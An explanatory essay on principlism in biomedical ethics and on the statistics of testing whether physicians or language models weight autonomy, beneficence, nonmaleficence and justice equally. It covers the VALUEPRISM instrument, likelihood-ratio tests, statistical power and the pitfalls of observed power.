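# Testing whether decision-makers weight ethical principles equally, and what small samples can show

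## The four principles as weights in a decision

Much of the teaching in biomedical ethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, rests on four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Respect for autonomy means honouring a patient's capacity to understand their situation and decide about it. Beneficence means taking active steps for the patient's welfare, and nonmaleficence means not causing the patient foreseeable harm. Justice means treating people fairly, including everyone else who depends on the same beds, drugs and staff. Philosophers call this approach principlism.

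The principles often conflict. When a patient in a psychiatric emergency refuses to stay in hospital and the doctor fears a suicide attempt, the doctor can let the patient go or place an involuntary hold, which keeps the patient in hospital for a time against their will. In a trade-press report on such holds, Kusterbeck bases the ethical case for them mainly on beneficence, since they protect people from dangerous acts that stem from an acute illness. But a hold also overrides the patient's refusal. One clinician in the report, who trains psychiatric residents, opens her lecture on holds with a slide on autonomy versus paternalism, and describes paternalism as beneficence "gone wrong".

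Principlism has no rule for deciding which principle prevails when two conflict. Its principles are prima facie duties, an idea that goes back to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross in 1930. A prima facie duty binds unless it conflicts with a stronger one. For example, people have a duty to keep promises, but most would break a lunch appointment to help at an accident. In a Bioethics Today essay marking the anniversary of their book, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress recall their conviction that nobody could convincingly rank the principles in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* likewise describes the principles as having no "a priori lexical ordering", meaning that no principle comes first in every case.

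Other writers have still wanted to rank the principles. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, describes both the old Hippocratic priority on doing no harm and the British ethicist Raanan Gillon's argument that autonomy should take priority over the rest, and notes that others reject any hierarchy. So two competent doctors can agree on every fact about the psychiatric patient, accept all four principles, and still make different recommendations.

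With no ranking of the principles, the decision depends on judgement about the case. Ethicists call this balancing, which *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) defines as determining the relative weight of conflicting principles. The same article argues that balancing requires a theory of what is good for people, which principlism lacks. In the statistical work, a weight is a number for how strongly a principle pulls a decision-maker towards the option that favours it. A decision-maker has uniform priorities if all four principles carry the same weight, and committed priorities if at least one carries a different weight from the others. "Committed" is a strong word for this, since a small difference is enough and the decision-maker need not be aware of it.

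Beauchamp and Childress left the ranking of the four principles open and did not recommend equal weights. A doctor who weights the principles equally is therefore no more faithful to principlism than one who leans towards autonomy, and favouring some principles over others in a test is not a fault.

The main reason to test for unequal weights is that language models now advise the public. Patients who dislike one doctor's priorities can change doctors or get a second opinion, and members of a hospital care team may disagree with each other. A language model offers less of this variety, because any tilt it has toward some principles over others reaches everyone who consults it. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this prospect a "deployment monoculture". The paper also cites earlier research in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted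 regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did, so a widespread tilt could cost money as well as override patients' wishes. To measure the tilt, the paper introduces VALUEPRISM, an instrument that estimates weights from the recommendations models and physicians make. It uses recommendations rather than stated priorities because the two can differ, for doctors and models alike.

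### From a dilemma to numbers

VALUEPRISM consists of 50 written cases and a method for analysing the answers. Each case describes a patient, and the decision-maker must pick one of two recommendations. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, drafted the cases from dilemmas in the bioethics literature. Physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts and rejected 60. Common reasons were that the choice depended more on clinical evidence than on values, or that the answer to another question, such as who had legal authority to decide for the patient, already determined the choice.

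Each option then gets a tag for each principle, and the decision-makers never see these tags. The tag is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it, and 0 if it is neutral. For example, an option promotes autonomy if it upholds or expands the patient's right to make informed decisions about their care, and violates autonomy if it overrides or disregards what the patient wants.

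In the psychiatric case, Chandak and colleagues tag the hold as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence and as violating autonomy and justice. For the calculation, we assume that discharge promotes autonomy, promotes justice (by freeing a scarce bed, say), violates nonmaleficence and is neutral towards beneficence. The value difference for each principle is the tag for the hold (option 1) minus the tag for discharge (option 2).

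| Principle | Hold | Discharge (assumed) | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Beneficence | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Justice | −1 | +1 | −2 |

A positive difference means the principle favours the hold, and a negative difference means it favours discharge. The difference ranges from -2 to 2, and reaches either extreme when one option promotes the principle and the other violates it.

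The designers barred cases in which both options promote, or both violate, the same principle. If both violated autonomy, for example, the difference for autonomy would be zero and the choice could reveal nothing about its weight. They also required each case to involve at least two principles and each option to have some ethical drawback, because if one option were better on every principle, everybody would choose it whatever their weights.

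The next step joins the value differences to the weights. Chandak and colleagues multiply each difference by the weight of its principle and add up the four products:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = (w_A × autonomy difference) + (w_B × beneficence difference) + (w_N × nonmaleficence difference) + (w_J × justice difference)

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 75%, for example, means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, log-odds of +1 mean about 73%, and log-odds of −1 mean about 27%. Log-odds are useful here because they can take any value, as a sum of weighted differences can, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

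Now give the psychiatric case to four imaginary decision-makers.

| Decision-maker | w_A | w_B | w_N | w_J | Log-odds of hold | Probability of hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Leans to autonomy | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Leans to nonmaleficence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +1.2 | 77% |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

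A single answer does little to distinguish the four decision-makers, since any of them might recommend either the hold or discharge. Their answers begin to diverge only over many cases in which the principles conflict in different ways.

### Equal weights, random choice and weights that change

A decision-maker who weights the four principles equally can still favour one option, as the second table shows. With equal weights, the log-odds are the shared weight times the sum of the four value differences, so the decision-maker in effect adds up points for each option and favours the one with the higher total. In the psychiatric case the sum is −1, which favours discharge. If the shared weight were 3 instead of 0.5, the log-odds would be −3, and the decision-maker would recommend discharge about 95% of the time.

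The equal-weights decision-maker is undecided only where the points cancel. If discharge were neutral towards justice, the justice difference would be −1, the sum would be 0, and the probability of a hold would be 50% however large the shared weight. On that one case, careful balancing and a coin toss would look exactly alike. (One changed tag was enough to produce the tie, so the labels matter a good deal.)

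Someone who decides by tossing a coin gives all four principles a weight of zero, and four zeros are equal weights, so random choices will look like uniform priorities in a test of equality. Much the same is true of someone who chooses for a reason unrelated to the tags, such as a habit of picking the shorter option. When a researcher fails to find unequal weights, the decision-maker may be balancing the principles evenly or may not be using them at all. To tell which, the researcher has to look at the size of the shared weight. If it is well above zero, the choices at least follow the principles.

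Weights may also shift from case to case. One of the VALUEPRISM vignettes concerns a newborn delivered at 25 weeks, on a ventilator, with severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want every life-sustaining treatment to continue, while several clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate. A doctor might reasonably give great weight to autonomy when an adult refuses a psychiatric hold, and much less when parents speak for a child who has never been able to hold a view. *Principles of Bioethics*, a University of Washington teaching guide, describes the task as determining which principle carries more weight "in the particular case". Page describes a study by Landau and Osmo in which Israeli social workers changed the importance they gave to principles according to the facts of each case.

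The formula cannot represent this, because it assigns each principle one weight for all 50 cases. Suppose the doctor's weight for autonomy is 1.0 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, while the other three principles stay at 0.5 throughout. The fitted weight for autonomy could be close to 0.5, and the doctor would seem to weight the principles equally even though autonomy never had the same weight as the others. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates priorities across cases and does not measure how those priorities vary with clinical context. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability and the Problem of Specification* examines what happens to principlism if moral judgement cannot be codified at all. In that case, four fixed weights can only roughly summarise how someone decides, though they may still be enough to reveal strongly unequal priorities.

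### Testing with a limited number of answers

A decision-maker who weights the four principles equally would almost never produce exactly equal estimates. Choices are partly random, so after 50 cases one principle will have the highest estimated weight by chance. The statistical question is how uneven the estimates must be before chance becomes a poor explanation.

Researchers start from the null hypothesis that the decision-maker has uniform priorities, and they keep this assumption unless the data are strong evidence against it. They then use a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well four free weights fit the answers with how well one shared weight does. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability that a decision-maker with equal weights would produce answers at least as far from the equal-weights pattern as those observed. If the p-value is below a threshold, by convention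 0.05, they reject equal weights and conclude that the priorities are committed.

A p-value of 0.30 shows only that answers this uneven would be fairly common if the weights were equal. They might be just as common if the weights were moderately unequal. Because the calculation assumes equal weights, the result does not mean there is a 30% chance that the weights are equal.

The test can make two kinds of error. The first is a false positive, which means rejecting equal weights when the weights are equal. The threshold fixes the rate of this error in advance. At a threshold of 0.05, a test that works as intended makes it for about one in twenty decision-makers who weight the principles equally.

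The opposite error is to miss a real difference, and choosing a threshold does not keep this error rare. How often it happens depends on the test's power, which is the probability that the test rejects equal weights when the weights differ by a stated amount. One convenient measure of that amount is the weight gap, the largest weight minus the smallest, which is 0.8 for the imaginary doctor who leans to autonomy. Power rises with the gap and the number of separate cases, and also depends on how the cases set the principles against each other. If a test had 30% power against a gap of 0.8, it would miss seven in ten doctors with priorities like hers, and the results would list their weights as not significantly different from equal.

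## The likelihood-ratio test of equal weights

The likelihood-ratio test compares a fit with four separate weights to one with a single shared weight. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper that introduced VALUEPRISM, applies the test separately to each of 12 language models and 25 physicians. Each physician answered every case once, for 50 answers, and each model answered every case ten times, for 500.

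The fit with separate weights uses the formula from the psychiatric case, which multiplies each value difference by its weight and adds up the results. The formula has no intercept, a constant added to the sum that would tilt every answer towards option 1 or every answer towards option 2, whatever the principles favoured. Chandak and colleagues left it out because they randomised the order of the two options, so a habit of picking whichever came first should even out.

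Under the null hypothesis the four weights are equal. With d standing for a value difference, the formula shrinks to:

log-odds of option 1 = w × (d_A + d_B + d_N + d_J)

The common size of the weights, w, remains free, so the null hypothesis includes the coin-tosser's weights of zero.

### What equal weights predict

When all the principles share one weight, the probability of choosing option 1 depends only on the sum of a case's value differences, whichever principles they come from. The table compares the psychiatric case, using the tags assumed earlier, with two invented cases. The last two columns give the probability of choosing option 1 for the imaginary decision-maker with equal weights of 0.5 and for the imaginary doctor who favors autonomy (weights of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2).

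| Case | d_A | d_B | d_N | d_J | Sum | Equal weights | Leans to autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hold | −2 | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 38% | 23% |
| Invented case X | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 38% | 55% |
| Invented case Y | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 65% |

The psychiatric case and case X involve different conflicts, but both sum to −1, so a decision-maker with equal weights must choose option 1 equally often in both. Raising the shared weight from 0.5 to 1 would lower the probability of choosing option 1 from 38% to 27% in both cases. No single shared weight can reproduce the choices of the doctor who leans to autonomy. This doctor chooses option 1 less than a quarter of the time in the psychiatric case and more than half the time in case X, because autonomy favours option 2 in the psychiatric case and option 1 in case X.

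Over many cases like Y, whose differences sum to zero, a decision-maker with equal weights should side with each principle about half the time, whatever the shared weight is. This makes these cases useful for detecting unequal weights. If the decision-maker keeps siding with autonomy in them, the explanation must be chance, unequal weights or some influence that the tags don't capture.

### Measuring the gain in fit

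For any set of weights, the formula gives a probability for each answer the decision-maker chose. The product of those probabilities is the likelihood of the weights, and the best-fitting weights maximize it. Since a product of 50 probabilities is a very small number, statisticians use its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. If the weights imply a 38% chance of a hold, for example, a decision to hold adds ln 0.38, or −0.97, to the log-likelihood, while a decision to discharge adds ln 0.62, or −0.48.

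The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from allowing separate weights:

statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with four weights − log-likelihood with one shared weight)

The statistic can't be negative. Four free weights can all take the same value, so they fit at least as well as one shared weight. They nearly always fit slightly better, even when the decision-maker's true weights are equal, because they also fit random variation in the answers.

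To judge whether a gain is larger than chance usually produces, researchers compare the statistic with a chi-square distribution, which it approximately follows when the null hypothesis is true and there are many answers. The distribution's shape depends on its degrees of freedom, the number of extra quantities the larger model estimates, which here is 4 − 1 = 3. A chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has an average of 3, so a statistic of 3 or 4 is unremarkable. A standard table, *χ2 distribution critical values*, shows that chance alone produces a statistic above 7.81 in 5% of cases and above 6.25 in 10%. At the conventional 5% threshold, a researcher rejects equal weights if the statistic is above 7.81.

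For 50 single answers, the chi-square distribution is only an approximation. A researcher can check it by simulating thousands of decision-makers who weight the principles equally and answer the same cases, then counting how often the statistic exceeds 7.81.

### An invented example with 48 cases

Four principles make six pairs. Suppose there are 48 cases, eight for each pair. In each case, one principle of the pair has a value difference of +1, the other has −1, and the remaining two have 0. A doctor answers each case once. The doctor favors autonomy in six of its eight conflicts with each of beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice, and splits four to four on each of the other three pairs.

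The scores in every case sum to zero, so under equal weights each answer has a probability of 50% and adds ln 0.5, or −0.693, to the log-likelihood. With separate weights, the best fit gives a 75% probability that an answer favors autonomy in each conflict involving it, and 50% for either side in the other conflicts.

| Conflicts | Cases | Split | Log-likelihood, equal weights | Log-likelihood, separate weights |
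|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy against another principle | 24 | 18 to 6 | −16.64 | −13.50 |
| Between the other three principles | 24 | 12 to 12 | −16.64 | −16.64 |
| Total | 48 | | −33.27 | −30.13 |

The whole gain comes from the 24 conflicts that involve autonomy. Their average contribution is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.1308. The test statistic is twice the total gain, or 48 × 0.1308 = 6.28.

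The statistic is below 7.81, and the p-value is about 0.10, so the test does not reject equal weights even though autonomy won three conflicts in four. The fitted weight for autonomy is 1.10 above each of the others, since a 75% chance of winning means log-odds of ln 3. This gap is larger than the 0.8 of the doctor who leans to autonomy, but with so few answers the test lacks the power to detect gaps of this size reliably. If autonomy had won seven of eight conflicts with each rival, three more wins in all, the statistic would have been 15.2 and the p-value below 0.0025.

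Part of the difficulty is that the test covers every kind of inequality. Suppose a researcher had predicted, before seeing the answers, that autonomy would have a different weight and the other three principles would share one. The larger model would then have only one extra weight, so the test would have 1 degree of freedom and a cut-off of 3.84. The same statistic of 6.28 would reject equal weights, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02. This test wouldn't be valid if the researcher chose autonomy after seeing the answers, because one principle will usually come out ahead by chance.

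The example is simpler than VALUEPRISM because the value differences in each case sum to zero. We can therefore use the answers to estimate how far apart the weights are, but not their common size. The larger model estimates three differences between weights and the null model estimates nothing, so the test still has 3 degrees of freedom. In VALUEPRISM, the value differences vary enough across the 50 cases for the researchers to estimate all four weights.

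### From weights to a value profile

Fitted weights are hard to compare by eye, partly because they can take any value, including negative ones. A negative weight means that the decision-maker tended to choose the option the principle counted against. Chandak and colleagues therefore convert the four weights into a value profile, four positive shares that sum to one. They divide each weight by 0.262, raise the number e (about 2.718) to the result, and divide by the total for all four principles:

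share of a principle = exp(its weight / 0.262) / (sum of exp(weight / 0.262) over the four principles)

This conversion is called softmax, and the divisor 0.262 is its temperature. A lower temperature makes the differences between shares larger. The likelihood-ratio test uses the weights themselves, so the temperature does not affect the p-value.

The researchers chose the temperature of 0.262 by simulation. They created 500 artificial decision-makers whose true weights summed to one, ranging from nearly all the weight on one principle to nearly equal weights. For each, they simulated 100 answers to every case and estimated the weights. They then tried 50 temperatures and kept the one whose estimated profiles were closest on average to the true weights. These profiles were very close, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0126, where 0 means identical profiles and 1 means no overlap.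 But each artificial decision-maker supplied 5,000 answers, a hundred times as many as a physician in the study, so this accuracy doesn't carry over to an individual physician's profile.

The calibration also affects how to read the shares. The next table shows the converted weights of the doctor who leans toward autonomy and of a second doctor whose weights are half as large.

| Principle | First doctor's weight | First doctor's share | Second doctor's weight | Second doctor's share |
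|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Beneficence | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Nonmaleficence | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Justice | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

Both doctors give autonomy half their total weight. The second doctor's weights sum to one, like those in the simulation, and her profile is close to her true proportions. The first doctor follows the principles more consistently, and the conversion turns that consistency into a more lopsided profile. A share of 0.80 for autonomy therefore doesn't mean autonomy accounts for 80% of a doctor's ethical reasoning, or decides 80% of the cases.

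Adding the same amount to all four weights leaves the profile unchanged, so a coin-tosser with four weights of zero has the same profile as a careful balancer with four weights of 3. In both cases, every share is 0.25.

It does preserve the weight gap. Dividing one share by another cancels the total, so the natural logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two weights divided by 0.262. Hence:

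weight gap = 0.262 × ln(largest share / smallest share)

For the first doctor, using an extra decimal place for the smallest share, this gives 0.262 × ln(0.80/0.038) = 0.80, which matches the difference between 1.0 and 0.2. The gap is easier to interpret than the shares because it is the log-odds that the most heavily weighted principle beats the least heavily weighted one when they conflict with differences of +1 and −1 and the other two principles are neutral. A gap of 0.80 means that the more heavily weighted principle wins about 69% of such conflicts.

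A profile can mislead when it is shown without its p-value. In the 48-case example, the fitted weights give autonomy a share of 0.96 and each of the other principles about 0.014. About one in ten decision-makers with equal weights would produce answers at least as uneven as this doctor's, but a chart of the shares alone would make the doctor seem to care about almost nothing except autonomy.

### What a rejection establishes

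If the statistic exceeds 7.81, the researcher has evidence that at least one weight differs from the others, provided the formula describes the choices reasonably well. The result doesn't show which one. A doctor might give autonomy and beneficence similar, heavy weights and justice almost none. The test could reject equal weights for her even though her answers give no reason to think she puts autonomy above beneficence. To support a claim about those two principles, a researcher has to compare their weights directly and report the uncertainty.

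With enough cases, even a small difference in weights can produce a small p-value. If the invented example had 1,680 cases instead of 48, the statistic would reach 8.4 with autonomy winning only 55% of its conflicts. That would be evidence against equal weights, even though equal weights would still describe the decisions well for most practical purposes. Studies should therefore report the weight gap along with the p-value.

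Repetition can also raise the statistic. The likelihood counts each of a language model's ten answers to a case as a separate observation. If a model made each of the 48 choices in the example ten times without variation, the statistic would be 62.8 instead of 6.28, although the model would have decided no more cases than the doctor.

The test also doesn't check whether either of the two models it compares is adequate. If a doctor always prefers the more active treatment, and that treatment is usually tagged as promoting beneficence, her fitted weight for beneficence will be high. The test may well then reject equal weights, even if she has given no thought to beneficence as a principle. Randomising the order of the options doesn't help, because her preference is about their content. Different tags for the same cases could also change the result.

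Some rejections will also be false. If all 37 decision-makers weighted the principles equally and the test worked as intended, it would still reject equal weights for about two of them at the 5% threshold. A single rejection that barely crosses the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the physician or model weights the principles unequally, even if the group as a whole has far too many rejections for chance to explain.

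### "Committed" and "non-uniform" priorities

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Chandak and colleagues described rejecting equal weights as evidence of "committed priorities rather than balanced consideration". In the later version, they say it indicates "non-uniform relative priorities across the four principles". The earlier wording is a much stronger interpretation of the same test.

"Balanced consideration" describes how someone reaches a decision, which the test doesn't measure. A doctor may think hard about all four principles and conclude that autonomy deserves the most weight. Ethicists would call that balancing, but the test would count it as a departure from equal weights. The paper's own analysis of written answers supports this distinction, since the models usually mention values on both sides of a dilemma before recommending an option. The contrast also wrongly suggests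 that anyone who passes the test has considered the principles evenly, when someone who decided by tossing a coin would usually pass.

The discussion in the earlier version extended the idea of "committed" priorities by comparing each model to "one opinionated physician". The later version's phrase, "non-uniform relative priorities", is clumsier but fits the evidence better. The later version's appendix still uses the older word in its heading, which refers to a test for "committed priorities".

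When the test doesn't reject equal weights, both versions carefully describe the decision-maker's priorities as "not distinguishable from uniform weighting at this sample size". The qualifier "at this sample size" is essential, because the doctor in the 48-case example fits this description even though her estimated weight gap is 1.10.

### When the weights change with the patient

A doctor whose weight for autonomy changes from case to case can appear to weight the principles equally, and we can use the 48-case design to quantify this.

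Suppose a doctor always sides with autonomy when an adult patient speaks for themselves, and never does when parents speak for a newborn. In each of the three pairs that involve autonomy, four of the eight cases concern an adult and four concern a newborn, so the doctor sides with autonomy in half of them. If the other pairs also split evenly, separate weights fit no better than a shared one. The statistic is then exactly 0 and the p-value is 1, the best possible result for equal weights, even though the doctor gives autonomy decisive weight in the adult cases and none in the newborn cases.

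A model with one set of weights for adults and another for newborns would show that she weights the principles unequally. It could match all 24 of her answers that involve autonomy, which would give a statistic of 33.3 against equal weights. The model estimates two sets of three differences, so the test has 6 degrees of freedom and the statistic would exceed the cut-off of 12.59. But the researcher would have to know in advance that the distinction between adults and newborns matters, and would need enough cases of each kind.

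The mix of cases also affects the ordinary test. If the same doctor applies the same rule to a set in which six of every eight cases concern adults and two concern newborns, autonomy wins six of eight conflicts with each rival, and the statistic is 6.28, as in the original example. With seven adults and one newborn in every eight, the statistic is 15.2, and the test firmly rejects equal weights. Her priorities are the same in all three sets, but the fitted weights average them over whichever patients the case writers included, so a different set of cases could reverse the result.

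Chandak and colleagues also fit a model that adds an adjustment for each case, shared by all the physicians and language models. The adjustment can account for some features of a case that push everyone towards the same option, such as an alarming prognosis. It doesn't solve the problem of shifting priorities, because each decision-maker still has a single weight for autonomy across all 50 cases.

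## How many decisions the test needs

In the 48-case example, a doctor sided with autonomy in three out of four conflicts, and the test still did not reject equal weights. Before anyone answers a case, a researcher can work out how often the test will miss a difference in weights by assuming a difference of a given size and calculating how large the test statistic is likely to be.

The 48-case design is a paired-comparison experiment, a method with a long history outside ethics. Food companies have used it to learn which products people prefer when they taste two at a time. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reviews the method. The test of equal preference among four products is the same likelihood-ratio test, also with 3 degrees of freedom. One taste test in the review collected 372 judgements on four versions of a product, more than seven times as many as each physician gave in the VALUEPRISM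 study.

### From a weight gap to the power of the test

When the four weights are equal, the statistic averages about 3. When they differ, the average rises by an amount called the noncentrality, written λ. It is twice the gain in log-likelihood that the true weights should produce, on average, over the best single shared weight. Suppose autonomy truly wins a proportion p of its 24 conflicts and the other three principles carry equal weights. Then:

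λ = 2 × 24 × [p × ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.5)]

At p = 0.75 the bracket equals 0.1308 and λ is 6.28. The statistic in the earlier example is also 6.28, because the invented doctor's answers split in exactly the proportions these weights would produce on average. Real doctors with these weights would get statistics that vary around 9.3, because random variation adds about 3.

The scatter approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is a mixture of ordinary chi-square distributions with 3, 5, 7, 9 and more degrees of freedom. The share of each one in the mixture is a Poisson probability, a standard formula for counts, here with an average count of λ/2:

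power = sum over j = 0, 1, 2, ... of (Poisson probability of j) × (chance that a chi-square with 3 + 2j degrees of freedom exceeds 7.81)

The chance of exceeding 7.81 is 5% with 3 degrees of freedom, 17% with 5, 35% with 7, 55% with 9 and 73% with 11. For λ = 6.28, the shares of these five distributions are 4%, 14%, 21%, 22% and 18%, and the rest belongs to distributions with more degrees of freedom, which usually exceed 7.81. Weighting each chance by its share gives a total of 54%, so the test would miss nearly half of the doctors who favor autonomy in three conflicts out of four.

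Researchers often aim for 80% power, which requires a noncentrality parameter (λ) of about 10.9 with 3 degrees of freedom. Because λ grows in proportion to the number of cases, we can calculate how many cases a test needs to reach that value. We approximated the figures below ourselves; none come from the studies.

| Conflicts autonomy truly wins | Weight gap | λ with 48 cases | Power with 48 cases | Cases for 80% power |
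|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.97 | 11% | about 540 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 2.19 | 21% | about 240 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 6.28 | 54% | about 83 |
| 82% | 1.52 | 10.64 | 79% | about 49 |

Forty-eight single answers are enough to detect a doctor who sides with autonomy more than four times in five, but far too few to detect one who does so three times in five. λ grows roughly with the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases. A paired-comparison test with 372 answers, divided evenly among the pairs, would have 80% power if the doctor sided with autonomy in about 62% of its conflicts with other principles.

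The test's power depends on all four weights, not only on the gap between the highest and lowest, so a power figure for a given gap is incomplete without them. In the table, autonomy's weight is 1.10 above the other three, which are equal, and the power is 54%. If autonomy and beneficence shared the higher weight and the other two principles shared the lower one, the same gap would give 68% power, because more of the 48 cases would set a higher-weighted principle against a lower-weighted one. With the same gap but only one principle at the top, one at the bottom and two halfway between, power would fall to 39%.

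Unequal weights are also easier to detect in the VALUEPRISM cases than in these invented ones, because a principle's value difference can reach 2 in either direction. A conflict of +2 against −2 doubles the effect of any weight gap on the log-odds, so if all 48 cases were of this kind, each row of the table would apply to a gap half as large. For the imaginary doctor who leans to autonomy, with weights of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the test would detect the unequal weights about 25% of the time with differences of 1 and about 73% of the time with differences of 2. VALUEPRISM mixes the two sizes, so the test's power to detect her unequal weights there probably lies between these figures. This is consistent with Chandak and colleagues being able to reject equal weights for one physician whose estimated gap was only about 0.5.

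Their cases also cover the six pairs of principles unevenly. Autonomy conflicts with nonmaleficence in 28 of the 50 cases, while justice conflicts with nonmaleficence in only 12. Other things being equal, the test is less likely to detect a physician who differs from the equal-weights pattern mainly in how she weighs justice against nonmaleficence.

### How far a non-rejection should change belief

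Suppose a reader thinks equal weights and one stated alternative are equally likely, and then learns only that the test did not reject. A decision-maker with equal weights produces this result 95% of the time. A decision-maker with the alternative weights produces it whenever the test misses, which has a probability of 1 minus the power. By Bayes' rule, which turns such probabilities into an updated belief:

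probability of equal weights after a non-rejection = 0.95 / (0.95 + 1 − power)

| Alternative: conflicts autonomy wins | Power with 48 cases | Probability of equal weights if the test does not reject | Probability of equal weights if it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11% | 52% | 31% |
| 65% | 21% | 55% | 19% |
| 75% | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| 82% | 79% | 82% | 6% |

Someone who thought equal weighting and a 65% tilt towards autonomy were equally likely should raise the probability of equal weighting from 50% to only about 55% after a non-rejection. A rejection would have lowered it to 19%. A non-rejection changes the probability so little because a test with 21% power would usually miss the tilt.

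Even odds are also a generous starting point for equal weights, because exact equality is a very specific claim. A reader might reasonably give it an initial probability of 20%. At 54% power, a non-rejection would then raise that only to about 34%.

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it has only failed to find a significant difference. They describe a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and injections known as sclerotherapy. The investigators enrolled 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the investigators thought worth finding, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, no higher than the usual false-positive rate. The investigators still concluded that the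 treatments were equally effective.

Low power can cause most studies in a series to miss a real effect. Altman and Bland also discuss 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five were statistically significant on their own, but the pooled results of all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths. It would have been wrong to treat the other 19 as evidence that the drugs did nothing. Counting physicians as balanced because a test did not reject equal weights for them would be the same mistake.

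The table of updated beliefs applies only to a reader who knows nothing except that the test did not reject. Anyone who has the answers should use them instead. In the 48-case example, autonomy won 18 of its 24 conflicts. If a researcher had named a 75% win rate in advance as the alternative, those answers would be about 23 times as probable under that alternative as under equal weights. A researcher who started with even odds would then lower the probability of equal weights from 50% to 4%. Knowing only that the test did not reject, the same researcher would have raised it to 67%.

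The result most favourable to equal weights is autonomy winning exactly 12 of 24 cases. That result is about 32 times as likely under equal weights as under a 75% win rate for autonomy, but only about 3 times as likely as under a 65% rate and 1.6 times as likely as under a 60% rate. With this few cases, even an exact tie is only weak evidence against a modest tilt towards one principle.

### Power calculated from the answers themselves

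After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate power by assuming that the observed effect is the true one. If this "observed power" is high, they argue, the test would have detected a real difference, so the non-significant result supports the null hypothesis. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after the experiment, and showed why this argument fails.

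Observed power adds no information to the p-value. For a given test, each p-value corresponds to one value of observed power, and a smaller p-value always means higher observed power. In the one-sided test that Hoenig and Heisey use as their main example, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%. The test of equal weights converts p-values to observed power differently but has the same problem, which we can see by treating the observed statistic as the true noncentrality.

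| Statistic | p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 12% |
| 3.00 | 0.39 | 27% |
| 6.28 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 7.81 | 0.05 | 64% |

The test doesn't reject equal weights for a doctor with a statistic of 1.00 or for one with 6.28. By the observed-power argument, the second doctor's result is better evidence for equal weights, because the test had higher observed power and still didn't reject them. But her answers are much further from the equal-weights pattern. Hoenig and Heisey call this contradiction the "power approach paradox".

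Observed power is also a poor estimate of true power. For decision-makers who weight the principles exactly equally, the test statistic averages 3. A statistic of 3 corresponds to an observed power of 27%, but the test rejects equal weights for these people only 5% of the time.

The 54% here is easy to confuse with the 54% in the earlier power table. The figure in the power table applies to any doctor for whom autonomy truly wins 75% of conflicts, and a researcher can calculate it before seeing any answers. The figure here assumes that one doctor's true win rate equals the 75% observed in her answers, but her true rate is uncertain.

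Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) disputes part of this, arguing that statisticians have been too lenient about power calculated before a study and too harsh about power calculated afterwards. When both rest on estimated effects, both are subject to the same uncertainty. That is a fair point, and it matters for anyone who plans a new study of physicians' priorities using the weight gaps from an old one. Those gaps could be far too large, especially if the planner takes them only from physicians for whom the test rejected equal weights. But observed power still isn't evidence for a null hypothesis, because it is still linked to the p-value.

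Hoenig and Heisey also reject a more respectable version of the argument, which calculates power for an effect chosen because it would matter in practice. If a test has high power against that effect, a nonsignificant result is supposed to show that the true effect is smaller. But power depends on the design and doesn't depend on the person's answers. All 25 VALUEPRISM physicians faced the same 50 cases, so the test has the same power against any stated set of weights for each of them. Power therefore can't distinguish a physician with a p-value of 0.06 from one with a p-value of 0.90.

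They recommend using a confidence interval instead, which gives the range of values compatible with the data. In the 48-case design, if every pair of principles splits four to four, the variance formula in Bradley gives a standard error of 0.5 for the difference between any two weights. The test statistic is then 0 and the p-value is 1, which does not show how uncertain the difference is. The 95% interval runs from about −0.98 to +0.98, so one principle could be winning anywhere from 27% to 73% of its conflicts with another.

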